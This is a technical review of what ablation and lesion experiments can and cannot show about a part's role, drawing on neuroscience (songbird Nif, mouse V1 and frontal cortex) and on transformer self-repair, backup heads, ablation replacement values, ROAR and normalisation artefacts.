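When the researchers removed the Nif input, many simulated neurons no longer reached their firing threshold. Activity moved along the chain more slowly and often died out before the end. The researchers then applied a simple rule after each run, lowering a neuron's threshold by a millionth of a volt if it had not fired and raising it by the same amount if it had fired too much. Within a few thousand runs, the chain was working again. Two other rules, which changed the neurons' electrical leakiness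 or the strength of their connections, had a similar effect.

The rule depends only on how much each neuron fires and includes no measure of song quality. The simulation shows that a circuit can recover a skill without any feedback about the skill. It also predicted that birds would sing more slowly and break off early just after losing Nif, as the birds with one-sided lesions did. But the researchers had chosen the model's parameters to approximate their experiments, and they do not exclude other mechanisms. The simulated neurons also adjust after each song, whereas the finches with two-sided lesions recovered during two days without singing. Some other activity would have to drive the adjustment in those birds.

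### Carrying a function and permitting it

A behaviour that disappears when a region is briefly silenced but returns after a lesion there has two possible explanations. The region may never have contributed anything specific to the behaviour, and silencing it may have disrupted the regions that did. Or the region may have produced the behaviour until the lesion, after which another region took over.

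Otchy and colleagues describe the difference with two terms from genetics. A region is *permissive* for a behaviour if the behaviour needs the region's activity from moment to moment but gets no essential information or computation from it. A region is *instructive* if it contributes essential information or computation that the rest of the system lacks.

A brain region can perform one function itself and only support other circuits in performing another. Finches need Nif to learn a song by imitation, even though they can later sing without it. Rats also need motor cortex to learn the lever sequence. *Distinct roles for motor cortical and thalamic inputs to striatum* traces this need to the motor cortex neurons that project to the dorsolateral striatum, a deeper region involved in movement. Rats without that part of the striatum had still not mastered the task after 30,000 attempts.

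Other researchers give motor cortex a larger role in performing skills. In *Cortex commands the performance of skilled movement*, Guo, Graves and colleagues (2015) trained mice to reach for a food pellet, grab it and eat it. Suddenly silencing the cortex stopped the mice from starting the movement or froze them partway through. As soon as the silencing ended, trained and hungry mice often made the whole movement, even without a pellet. This is good evidence that cortical activity can trigger the skill, but weaker evidence that the cortex stores the movement, because a burst of cortical activity could also trigger a pattern stored elsewhere. Silencing did not affect untrained forelimb movements, so it did not disable the motor system in general, but it could still have disturbed a downstream circuit specific to the skill.

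### Evidence that separates the two explanations

Whether recovery requires practice can help show whether an animal has relearned a task. Neuroscience News' *How the Brain Bounces Back* describes mice that had learned to detect an object with their whiskers. Both brief silencing and permanent lesions of the somatosensory cortex, which processes touch, impaired them at first. The lesioned mice had fully recovered by the next session, but their recovery depended on experience, and returning to the task early helped. This suggests that they relearned the task, perhaps using another region, but it does not establish that they used the somatosensory cortex for it before the lesion.

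Recovery without practice doesn't prove that a region is merely permissive either. Caltech's *Birds Overcome Brain Damage to Sing Again* describes finches that regained their songs without practice after researchers disrupted HVC itself, which no one regards as merely permissive for song. The case that Nif is permissive therefore depends heavily on the recordings, in which HVC's activity faltered after the loss of Nif and then returned to its earlier pattern.

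A more direct test is to silence the suspected replacement, as biologists did when they gave a Rac1 inhibitor to T cells that lacked CDC42. Sato, Itokazu and colleagues (2019), in *Interhemispherically dynamic representation of an eye movement-related activity in mouse frontal cortex*, trained mice to move their eyes towards a light. They then silenced, for one second at a time, a frontal area on one side of the brain that controls eye movements towards the opposite side. In one group of four mice, the results were:

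| Condition | Trials with the eye movement made within one second |
|---|---|
| First day, no silencing | 52% |
| First day, one side silenced | 10% |
| After about four days of repeated silencing, one side silenced | 56% |
| After recovery, both sides silenced | 19% |

The matching area on the other side had evidently become necessary. It does not seem to have been needed from the start, because in the researchers' earlier work, silencing this area on one side had no significant effect on eye movements towards that same side. Recordings from other mice support this, since the number of neurons in the unsilenced area that preferred the affected direction rose from 18 to 69 as the mice recovered.

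This test works only if the experimenter knows where to look. Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2023), in *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*, devised one that does not require finding the replacement. They trained 13 mice to lick when a faint striped pattern appeared on a screen, and measured how much contrast the mice needed to detect it. They then silenced the primary visual cortex, V1, in three stages:

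1. For six sessions, light silenced V1 on about a third of the trials. The mice needed much more contrast on those trials.
2. For another six sessions, the light stayed on throughout. By the first full day, the mice did about as well as they had on trials without silencing.
3. The researchers went back to silencing V1 on a third of the trials. The deficit returned on the first day.

If V1 had only been keeping another region working, that region should have adjusted to V1's absence during the second stage, and brief silencing in the third stage should have had little effect. Brief silencing should also have had little effect if the mice had permanently relearned the task through another route. Quintana and colleagues conclude that the mice normally use V1, can switch to another source when V1 is unavailable for long enough, and switch back when it returns.

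In the second stage, the mice's hit rates at the start of a session were comparable to those at the end of the previous one. If the other region had readjusted to V1's presence between sessions, when V1 worked normally, the mice should have started each session badly and improved as it went on. The continuous light reduced firing in V1 by about 76% in test recordings, so some of the recovered performance might have relied on the remaining activity. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because mice with V1 removed also recovered substantially.

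Whether V1 counts as instructive also depends on the definition. Under Otchy and colleagues' strict definition it does not, because the mice can get enough information elsewhere to do most of the task. Quintana and colleagues call V1 instructive because it normally supplies the information, whether or not there is a substitute. By their definition, a region can perform a function and still be dispensable.

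### Neither test is the standard for the other

Briefly silencing a region shows whether a behaviour depends on it while the rest of the brain is still adapted to its presence. A lesion, tested later, shows whether the brain can produce the behaviour without the region after having time to adjust. The acute test can overstate a region's role, as it did for Nif, and the chronic test can understate it, as it would for V1, so neither result can be used as the standard for judging the other.

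Each method can also err in the opposite direction. When Quintana and colleagues removed V1, many neurons died in the part of the thalamus that relays visual signals. The lasting part of the deficit may come from that secondary damage, in which case the lesion overstates V1's role. *Methods matter*, a review of temporary and permanent lesions, gives an example from monkeys in which lesions can understate a region's role. Permanently removing either of two structures that control rapid eye movements causes only a passing deficit, but removing both causes a lasting one. Someone who removed each structure separately and tested after the deficit had passed could wrongly conclude that neither matters.

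Acute silencing can also miss a region's real contribution, because some compensation is fast. *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation* reports that silencing a parietal area on one side of a monkey's brain biased its choices away from the opposite side, but that the bias faded over a few hundred trials and from one session to the next. *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination* reports that the effects of silencing MT, an area long known for its role in seeing motion, also disappeared on two timescales. An experimenter who averaged over a long session could easily have found no effect.

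Whether an animal needs a brain region can also depend on the task. *Columnar Lesions in Barrel Cortex Persistently Degrade Object Location Discrimination Performance* describes very small lesions in the part of the mouse cortex that receives signals from the whiskers. The mice could still report whether an object was present, but they permanently lost some of their ability to tell where it was.

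## How a network compensates for ablation without any training

A transformer can partly compensate for an ablation within a single forward pass, without any change to its weights, whereas a brain needs time to adjust to a loss, even if only a few hundred trials. Because of this self-repair, an ablation may barely change the transformer's output even if the ablated part contributed a great deal to it.

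### Direct and total effects

The residual stream is a sum, so each component adds its own amount to the score of the correct next token. The *direct effect* of an ablation is the change in that score when the component's contribution disappears and every other component's output stays the same. The *total effect*, which an ordinary ablation measures, is the change when later components also recompute their outputs from the altered stream.

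One would expect the total effect to be at least as large as the direct one, because later components lose an input they may need. In most layers of their model, McGrath and colleagues found the reverse. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the gap between the two:

$$\text{self-repair} = \text{total effect} - \text{direct effect}$$

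In one example, an attention head adds 0.5 to the correct token's score, but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2. The self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

At least three different mechanisms could supply that 0.3. Suppose the correct token's score starts at 15:

| Mechanism | State | Head | Later unit | Everything else | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | Intact | 0.5 | 0 | 14.5 | 15.0 |
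| | Head ablated | 0 | 0.3 | 14.5 | 14.8 |
| Counterweight | Intact | 0.5 | −0.3 | 14.8 | 15.0 |
| | Head ablated | 0 | 0 | 14.8 | 14.8 |
| Rescaling | Intact | 0.5 | 0 | 14.5 | 15.0 |
| | Head ablated | 0 | 0 | 14.5 × 1.02 | 14.8 |

A *backup* is a component that contributes only when the head fails, while a *counterweight* always cancels part of what the head writes and so has nothing to cancel once the head is gone. Rescaling happens because the network divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length before computing the final scores. Ablating a head usually shortens the stream, so whatever remains in it has a larger effect on the scores, and here a 2% change is enough.

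The final score is the same in all three cases, but the implications for removal differ. A network with a backup has a second source for the answer, while one with a counterweight may not, and in that case the head's net contribution was only 0.2 before ablation.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 Small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues came across self-repair in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) while tracing how GPT-2 Small completes sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone. The model should answer "Mary". Three attention heads, the *name movers*, copy the right name to the output. To check that they hadn't missed any, the researchers ablated all three at once, replacing their outputs with averages from similar sentences about three unrelated people. The gap between the two names' scores shrank by only 5%.

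The researchers then looked for heads that had begun to influence the output directly after the ablation, and labelled the eight strongest *backup name movers*. Four of these had already behaved much like name movers before the ablation, while the other four had copied both names or the wrong one. They guessed that this compensation was caused by *dropout*, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them.

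In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) returned to the same heads. When they set the three name movers to zero, the gap between the names fell from 2.57 to 2.29, or about 11%, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. To test whether this rise mattered, they repeated the ablation but held the backup heads at their outputs from the intact network. The gap fell by a further 0.57. The backup heads were therefore supporting the answer, although "backup" is a slightly misleading name because they were already contributing before the ablation.

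Gong and colleagues also prove that a perfectly dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component on standard measurements of the intact network. They therefore ablated each head with the name movers present and again with them absent, and ranked heads by how much more damage the ablation did when the name movers were absent. This ranking placed a known backup above another head 94% of the time, versus 67% for the best method that used only the intact network.

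### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues ablated one layer at a time in a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. They tested it on 1,209 factual prompts and took the replacement outputs from 15 other prompts. The model compensated for the ablations even though it had been trained without dropout, so they ruled out dropout as a general explanation.

When an attention layer was ablated, a later one sometimes increased its contribution. This is called the *Hydra effect*, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. Late MLPs normally lower the score of the model's top-ranked token, but they lowered it less when an attention layer that promotes that token was ablated. In the middle layers, where both responses were strongest, they together restored about 70% of the lost score.

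The mixture changed with depth. When the researchers ablated attention layer 23, nearly all of the response came from MLPs that had stopped suppressing the answer. The size of that layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variation in the response. This figure measures how closely the response tracked the direct effect, not how much of the loss the network recovered.

It is odd that training produces this robustness, since nobody ablates a model in normal use. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself may occasionally break a component, which would favour networks that can tolerate the loss.

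### Repair on ordinary text

All of these experiments used narrow sets of prompts. Rushing and Nanda instead ablated individual heads on ordinary text, including, for Pythia-1B, a million tokens of its training data. They found self-repair in several model families, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the correct token's score even rose when they ablated a head that had supported it.

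Rescaling accounted for much of this repair. When a last-layer head of Pythia-160M was ablated, no later heads or MLPs could respond, so rescaling was the only possible source of repair, and repair still occurred. Across many layers, repair from rescaling averaged about 30% of a head's direct effect. The researchers consider this figure only a rough guide, because they had to cap extreme values to get a usable average. The choice of replacement for a head's output also matters. For another head of the same model, on the tokens where it contributed most, replacing its output with zeros shortened the residual stream every time, while replacing it with outputs from other text did so 91% of the time.

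Much of the remaining repair came from small sets of neurons that normally counteract the head. In Llama-7B, for example, just one of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP often made up for a tenth or more of a head's direct effect. The neurons responsible varied from prompt to prompt. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have one clear explanation.

They also speculate about why true backups might exist. Each layer may refine a draft answer in the stream, so that several heads can do the same job and the first one to do it leaves a signal that it is done. If an experimenter ablated that head, the signal would be missing and a later head would do the job. In GPT-2 Small, giving the backup heads the stream that the name movers normally receive did make them copy names. But some other common types of head don't seem to have such backups.

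### Ablation as a dose

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that self-repair has a single explanation. On this account, later units oppose a part's signal all the time rather than reacting to its loss, and ablating the part ends that opposition. Because complete removal tests only one signal strength, the researchers varied the strength of the signal.

The study asked four models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters each, whether statements were true or false. Every true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. The study measured the *verdict margin*, which is the average score of the correct answer words minus that of the incorrect ones. In each model, one or two neurons, called the *core*, accounted for much of the verdict. Replacing the core's values with those from the partner statement removed 53% to 57% of the margin.

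Suppose a core neuron has activation $a$ on one statement and $a'$ on its partner, with midpoint $m = (a + a')/2$. Setting the neuron to any value $v$ is then equivalent to giving it a dose

$$\lambda = \frac{2(v - m)}{a - a'}.$$

At $\lambda = 1$ the neuron has its normal value, at $\lambda = 0$ it carries no information about which statement the model was given, and at $\lambda = -1$ it has its partner's value. For example, if $a = 6$ and $a' = 2$, the midpoint is 4. Setting the neuron to zero gives $\lambda = 2(0 - 4)/4 = -2$, which moves it one and a half times as far from its normal value as a complete reversal of its signal would, instead of removing the signal.

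None of the usual kinds of ablation controls the dose. Replacing a core neuron's output with an average gives a dose near 0 over a balanced set of statements, but individual pairs received doses as large as 5.1 in magnitude. Replacing it with the output from another statement tends to give a dose near 1 or −1, depending on whether that statement is true or false. This lack of control may have caused some of the noise in earlier experiments.

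### Telling a counterweight from a switch

With the core at dose $\lambda$, the researchers measured what each later unit contributed to the verdict. They gave the unit the value it takes on the partner statement, with the partner's core dosed in the same way, and recorded how much of the margin disappeared. A positive contribution $E$ means that the unit supports the verdict, and a negative one means that it opposes it. Within the natural range of the core's activations, from $\lambda = 1$ to $\lambda = -1$, most units roughly followed a straight line:

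$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Here *own* is the unit's contribution when the core's signal is neutral, and $\gamma$ is how strongly the unit depends on that signal. The unit is a counterweight if $\gamma$ is negative and a *relay*, which passes the signal on, if $\gamma$ is positive.

In the Mistral model, one neuron's own contribution is about −0.39 and its slope is about −0.40. According to its line, it lowers the margin by 0.79 when the core is intact and by 0.39 when the signal is neutral, and it has almost no effect when the signal is reversed. The neuron would therefore oppose the verdict in both of the first two conditions, but a researcher who compared only those two would see its contribution rise by 0.40 and might conclude that it was compensating.

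The intermediate doses distinguish a counterweight from a backup that switches on. A counterweight's contribution should change as soon as the signal does, while a backup should stay at its resting level until the signal falls past some threshold. In the earlier example, halving the head's output would change the counterweight's contribution from −0.3 to −0.15, but a backup might still contribute nothing.

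The researchers fitted lines to the results at doses 1, 0 and −1, and only then measured the response at ½ and −½. The lines' predictions typically missed by 9% of a unit's range and explained 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model. Of the 81 units that the core could influence, 68 (52 counterweights and 16 relays) had slopes reliably different from zero. The other 13 failed this test because their slopes were too close to zero or too uncertain, not because they behaved like switches.

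This is good evidence against a sharp switch in the units that responded most, but it doesn't show that the response is exactly linear. A quadratic curve fitted the intermediate doses better. A backup also doesn't have to switch on sharply, and one that came on gradually could also produce a straight line.

Another Mistral neuron has an own contribution of 0.095 and a slope of −0.093, so it contributes only 0.002 when the core is intact and 0.095 when the signal is neutral. The paper counts it as a counterweight because its slope is negative, which would mean that two steady contributions happen to cancel in the intact network. But the same numbers would also fit a backup that is almost dormant until the signal weakens. The claim that the opposition existed before the ablation is therefore most convincing for units that measurably lower the margin in the intact network.

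The weights provide some further support. In all four models, units whose input weights aligned more closely with what the core writes tended to have steeper slopes. But the alignment doesn't predict whether a slope is positive or negative, and it correlates with a unit's effect in the intact network about as well as it does with the slope. Before instruction tuning, the models responded in much the same way, so instruction tuning did not create the effect.

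### The name movers again

The researchers also applied doses to two of GPT-2 Small's name movers. The published circuit has ten heads in later layers. Seven of them followed the law, all as counterweights, and Wang and colleagues had labelled five of those seven as backups. The head with the steepest slope, −0.89, suppresses whichever token the network currently predicts most strongly. The next steepest slope was −0.13.

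At first, one head appeared to be an exception because its response fell and then rose. When the researchers controlled the strong suppressing head as well as the name movers, the response became nearly straight. The head had been receiving much of the signal indirectly.

These results conflict less with those of Gong and colleagues than the words "backup" and "counterweight" suggest. Both show a graded response, and the backup heads can contribute positively in the intact network and still have a negative slope. But the experiments use different methods to disturb the name movers and to measure a head's contribution, so their numbers do not show how much of the repair comes from each source.

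A different experiment makes it seem less likely that a single mechanism explains the compensation. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports removing ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M, one after another. Suppression by later heads fell almost to zero, and backup heads contributed more. The researchers then left the retrieval heads in place and hid their direct output only from selected later heads. The suppressing heads again suppressed less, but the backup heads did not contribute more. So losing the direct input is enough to reduce suppression by these heads, while the backup response seems to depend on some other change in the residual stream.

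### How much of self-repair is rescaling

Rushing and Nanda attributed a substantial part of self-repair to rescaling, while *Every Ablation Is a Dose* attributes no more than 4.5% of the response to it in the three units examined for this. Part of the paper's argument is that several units changed from opposing the verdict to supporting it. Rescaling can't cause that change, because it multiplies every contribution by a positive number, which alters the contribution's size but not its sign.

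The two results do not conflict, because the interventions differ. Deleting a head usually shortens the stream, but replacing a core neuron's value with its partner's does not necessarily shorten it, and larger doses can lengthen it. The paper says that its estimate does not carry over to deletion. Gong and colleagues deleted heads, and when they kept the rescaling factor fixed, the backup heads still showed about 80% of their increase in importance. Rescaling therefore cannot explain most of what those heads do, though it may explain much more of the repair elsewhere.

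So far, the evidence for the dose law comes only from one true-or-false task, with the answer read at one token, and one circuit in GPT-2 Small. The researchers chose most of the units because their weights promote or suppress words related to truth, and the linear fits fail when doses go beyond the natural range. The paper does not rule out true switch-on backups or show whether the law explains any recovery after unlearning.

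### A search that found almost no backup

Some capabilities may have no backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, 2026) studied how GPT-2 Small and three newer models with 3 to 4 billion parameters predict whether a sentence should continue with a person or a thing. For example, "The victim was examined by the" calls for a person, while "The victim was blinded by the" favours an inanimate cause.

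For each model, they ranked the connections between components by estimated importance and looked for the smallest set that restored at least 85% of the difference between such sentences. These sets contained between about 2% and 13% of the connections. Disrupting the top 20 connections reduced the difference to less than a tenth of its normal size in every model. Of the other sets of 20 they tried, even the most damaging left more than half of the difference.

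They then removed the whole set and repeated the search on what remained, which should have found a compact backup if there was one. The best replacement restored less than 0.05% of the difference in each of the four models. When they removed only the top 20 connections, the best replacement restored at most 5.6%.

Punzo and colleagues note that the search could have missed a backup spread thinly over many connections, because it used the same ranking method and the same task throughout. The position of the removed connections may also matter. One of the most important carried information from the input to the first MLP, and cutting a connection that early could remove information that any later backup would need. The name movers, by contrast, are near the end of their circuit, so ablating them leaves the information about the names available to other heads.

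### What ablation can establish about removal

Whatever compensates for an ablation was already in the network. So if a developer disables the components thought to hold a dangerous capability and the model still shows that capability, it is still present, whichever kind of self-repair is responsible. The same applies to a permanent weight edit without further training, because self-repair can occur every time the edited model runs.

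A small drop in performance is much weaker evidence about the part itself. McGrath and colleagues warn against inferring from it that the part was unimportant. The three name movers, for example, supply the correct name in the intact network, yet removing all of them reduces the gap by only 5% or 11%, depending on the kind of ablation. Even the weaker conclusion that the network doesn't need the part holds only while the parts that compensate for it are working.

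An experimenter can check for hidden importance by comparing the total effect with the direct effect, or by holding later components at their normal outputs during the ablation. Ablating a suspected replacement at the same time is often more informative, as it was when Sato and colleagues silenced both sides of the mouse brain. In GPT-2 Small, ablating the name movers and their backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the damage from ablating each group separately. Intermediate doses can help show whether the replacement was already active.

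Rushing and Nanda point out that self-repair is usually incomplete and that a few components matter far more than the rest, so ablation still finds most of the important ones. That may be enough to roughly map how a network works, but it is less reassuring for someone trying to remove a capability, because the components that ablation misses may be enough to preserve the capability.

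## When ablation damages more than its target

Self-repair makes an ablated part look less important than it was. Ablation can also make a part look more important than it was. Silencing Nif, for example, garbled songs that finches can sing without it. In an artificial network, a common cause of this error is the value the experimenter substitutes for the part's output. Training tunes later layers to the range of outputs that earlier parts produce, so a value outside that range can make the later layers fail even if the ablated part contributed nothing to the task.

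### Inputs that later layers never met in training

Suppose a unit outputs 9 on half of all inputs and 11 on the other half. Its output only indicates which half the input belongs to. Replacing the output with 10 removes that information and changes the output by 1. Replacing it with 0 removes the same information but changes the output by 9 or 11, to a value that later layers have never received from this unit. If the network still works with 10 but fails with 0, the missing information can't be the cause of the failure.

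Damage from ablation spreads easily in a transformer because every component reads from the same residual stream. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) gives this as the reason zeroing a component irrelevant to a task can disturb later components that matter for it.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) divides the damage from ablation into *deletion*, the loss of the information a part carried, and *spoofing*, the damage caused by the value that replaces it. The replacement may make the network treat its input as a different one, or it may conflict with the rest of the stream and put the network in a state that no training input produced. Someone who wants to know what a part contributes is interested only in deletion, but an ordinary ablation measures both together.

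### What to put in the part's place

Li and Janson compared replacement values for the attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2 Small, using the sentences about Mary and John that researchers had used to discover the name movers. They measured damage as the distance between the ablated model's predictions and the intact model's.

| Replacement | What the part outputs instead | Damage for the median component (optimal = 1) |
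|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zeros | 9.0 |
| Resample | Its output on another prompt, chosen at random | 5.6 |
| Mean | Its average output over the task's prompts | 3.0 |
| Counterfactual | Its output on the same sentence with other names | 1.1 |
| Optimal | The constant that does the least damage | 1 |

If $M(x)$ is the intact model's prediction for input $x$, and $M_a(x)$ is its prediction with the part's output fixed at $a$, the optimal constant is

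$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathcal{L}\big(M_a(x),\, M(x)\big),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart the two predictions are. No formula gives $a^*$ directly, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent, leaving the network's weights alone.

Zero and mean ablation also use constants, so neither can do less damage than the best constant, $a^*$. Resample ablation uses varying values, but its expected damage is the average of what each value would do as a constant, so it can't do less damage than $a^*$ either. All four methods remove all the information the component carried about the current input, so any damage that zero, mean or resample ablation does beyond the optimal level must be spoofing. For the median component, spoofing accounts for about 89% of the damage from zero ablation, 82% from resample ablation and 67% from mean ablation.

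Resampling probably does worse than the mean here because a name mover's output on another sentence promotes a specific wrong name, while an average over many sentences promotes no particular name. Counterfactual ablation limits spoofing by keeping the rest of the sentence the same. But it needs suitable pairs of sentences, which may not exist for a broad capability, and the replacement can still carry some information about the original sentence.

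The choice of what replaces a component's output also affects which components look important. Li and Janson ranked components by the damage from ablating them. The ranking from zero ablation had a correlation of 0.59 with the ranking from counterfactual ablation, compared with 0.91 for optimal ablation.

Optimal ablation, which replaces a part's output with a constant fitted to minimise damage, can understate the part's role. The constant preserves anything the part does identically on every input. Fitting it to minimise damage may also favour a value that makes self-repair, in which other parts compensate for the loss, more likely.

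Replacing components with zeros can do less damage than replacing them with means or resampled outputs. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports an experiment that kept only the components thought to produce a prediction and replaced everything else. The prediction survived in 33% of cases with zeros, 5% with means and 3% with resampled outputs. When the experiment replaced only those components, the results of the three methods differed by at most seven percentage points.

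### When any plausible value will do

DINOv3, a vision transformer, provides an unusually clear example of off-distribution damage. Besides its image-patch tokens, it has four *register tokens*, which correspond to no part of the image and which the network can use to store global information. Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026), in *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, zeroed the registers throughout the network. The accuracy of an image classifier using the network's output fell from 62.0% to 25.4%. But accuracy stayed at about 62% when they replaced the registers with average register values, random noise with the same mean and variance, or registers from other images.

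Zeroing four random patch tokens instead lowered performance by at most one percentage point, so zeroing four tokens does not always break the network. The network needs register-like values in the register positions, but for this task those values do not have to come from the image it is processing.

The substitutes barely changed DINOv3's representation of the image patches, which could mean they were too weak a test. But they changed it more in DINOv2, an older model, and accuracy still stayed within a point of normal. Mean replacement can also expose a real dependence. When Parodi and colleagues used it on the token that summarises the whole image, accuracy dropped to 0.1%, chance level for 1,000 classes.

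Replacing activations with realistic values can still put a network in an unrealistic state. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. If a network's natural activations fill a disc of radius 1, combining the first coordinate of the natural point (1, 0) with the second coordinate of the natural point (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc at a distance of 1.41 from its centre.

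Such a departure may be harmless, or it may activate pathways that the network never normally uses. Distance alone does not reliably distinguish the two cases. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models and looked for interventions that produced the expected answer through them. On a pronoun-choice task, distance to the nearest natural activation identified these interventions worse than chance in every model. But in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, they found almost no successful interventions that relied on abnormal activity in individual units.

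### Removing pixels and retraining

Image researchers met the same problem when they evaluated *attribution methods*, which score how much each pixel contributed to a network's decision. The usual test was to blank out the highest-scoring pixels and measure how far accuracy fell. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that this test can mislead. They blanked out 90% of pixels at random, and a network that classified 76.7% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly fell to 0.5%. New networks trained from scratch on blanked photographs reached 63.5%. Most of the drop therefore came from the unfamiliar look of the images rather than from lost information.

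The *ROAR* (RemOve And Retrain) test takes the pixels that an attribution method scores highest, blanks them out in both the training and test images, and trains five new networks on the modified training images. If the attribution method is good, removing the pixels it chooses should hurt performance more than removing random pixels.

ROAR changed the ranking of the methods. Three widely used ones (gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop) seemed to work without retraining, but after retraining they did no better than random choice, and often worse. Two others, VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, which combine 15 noisy estimates for each image, did far better than random on all three image datasets.

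A small artificial dataset illustrates why the older test failed. Only 4 of its 16 features carried information, and Hooker and colleagues removed the features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 useless ones. Accuracy soon fell without retraining, as it would if the informative features had been removed first, but with retraining it held until all the useless features were gone.

The main objection to ROAR is that retraining produces a different network. Suppose the original recognises dogs by their ears, and an attribution method correctly picks out the ears. A new network trained on dogs with blanked ears may learn to recognise them by their paws. Accuracy then hardly falls, and ROAR gives the method a poor score even though it was right about the original network. The new network might even learn from the shape of the blanked area, since the method chooses different pixels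 for each image.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network differs from the original. They argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the missing pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy holds, the pixels may have been useless or redundant. Removing more and more pixels can expose redundancy, because accuracy should drop sharply once the last copy of the information is gone. But the score directly measures only what a network can learn without the pixels, so what the original network used has to be inferred.

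### A part that carried something else

*Beyond receptive fields* (Tian, 2026) compares ablation with training from scratch for parts of a network rather than pixels. The network reads a stretch of chromosome with 4,096 positions and labels each position by which of two populations it came from. It has nine blocks of *convolutions*, which compute each position's output from a window of nearby positions. Each output can depend on 9 positions with one block and 2,049 with all nine.

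To measure how much the longer reach improved accuracy, Tian removed the eight later blocks from trained networks and separately trained networks with only the first block. On simulated genomes, ablation lowered accuracy by 35.1 percentage points, while training without the blocks lowered it by 4.2. On real human sequences, the drops were 29.2 and 1.8 points. Compared with training from scratch, ablation therefore overstated the blocks' contribution 8.3-fold on simulated genomes and 16.1-fold on human sequences.

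The cause was *normalisation*, a routine step that rescales activations to keep them in a stable range. For position $t$ it computes

$$z_t = \gamma\,\frac{x_t - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are a mean and a standard deviation, and training sets $\gamma$ and $\beta$. In these networks $\mu$ and $\sigma$ came from the whole sequence, so every position received a summary of all the others, however short the reach of the convolutions.

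Together, the other values of $x$ influence $z_t$ as much as $x_t$ does. Adding the same amount to every $x$ leaves $z_t$ unchanged, so the combined effect of the other values must exactly cancel the effect of $x_t$. This route is easy to miss because each distant position has only a tiny effect on its own.

The summary was useful because the labels came in long runs. The simulated sequences switched population 0.29 times on average and the real ones 0.13 times, so most had only one label. On the easiest simulated data, a one-block network labelled 96.3% of positions correctly when it normalised over the whole sequence and 72.3% when it normalised each position separately.

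Each block contains its own normalisation layers, so removing the blocks also removed part of the route that carried the summary. The remaining weights had been trained with the full route and could not use the normalisation layers that were left to make up the loss. A network trained with one block from the start learned to get the summary from the layers it had.

Tian tested this explanation by changing only the normalisation, with these results at one level of difficulty:

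| Normalisation | Does it carry a summary of the sequence at test time? | Cost by ablation (points) | Cost by training without the blocks (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 42.5 | 37.4 | 1.1 |
| Each position separately | No | 43.7 | 37.4 | 1.2 |
| Batch | No | 46.6 | 36.9 | 1.3 |
| Instance | Yes | 41.7 | 4.2 | 9.8 |
| Group | Yes | 41.0 | 4.5 | 9.1 |

Batch normalisation is a useful control because it pools along the sequence during training but uses fixed constants at test time. The gap almost vanishes with batch normalisation too, so the gap depends on pooling along the sequence at test time.

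The damage from ablation hardly varies from row to row. An experimenter with only those numbers could not tell a network that needs long reach from one that can easily do without it.

Ablation also produced a false trend, in which harder tasks appeared to rely much more on the long-range blocks. In a shallower cut that spared more blocks, the share of above-chance accuracy that survived ablation fell from 79% on the easiest data to 28% on the hardest. For networks trained without the ablated blocks, the share fell only from 97% to 90%.

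These controls make normalisation the likely cause, but they leave some doubt about how the ablated network fails. Removing blocks also changes the activations that the surviving layers average, so the summary the network receives may be distorted as well as incomplete. Tian used three training runs per condition and, for the real data, one chromosome and one pair of populations. The advantage of whole-sequence normalisation shrinks as labels switch more often. Transformers usually normalise each token separately, which prevents normalisation from carrying information between tokens, and only 2 of the 13 published sequence labellers that Tian checked normalised across the whole sequence.

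Whether the ablation result is overstated also depends on what the experimenter wants to know. The trained network did depend on the removed blocks, and ablation measured that dependence correctly, but it would be wrong to conclude that the task requires their long reach. Tian recommends retraining once with normalisation that can't carry the summary, then repeating the ablation to see whether the conclusion changes.

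### Controls for selectivity

Removing any sizeable set of components will harm a network somewhat, so an ablation result needs to be compared with the result of removing a matched random set. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, identified the heads and MLPs that mattered most for each of six tasks in several language models. They then ablated a random set with the same number of heads and MLPs. Ablating the identified components usually did more damage than ablating the random set.

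But the same components failed a second control, which measured the effect on other tasks. With one of the two methods for finding important components, ablating a task's own set lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 points more than ablating another task's set. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six sets shared 17 components, 14 of them MLPs. When Li and Subramani selected individual neurons instead, the difference rose to 29.4 points. A random control alone would therefore not have shown that the components are important for almost everything.

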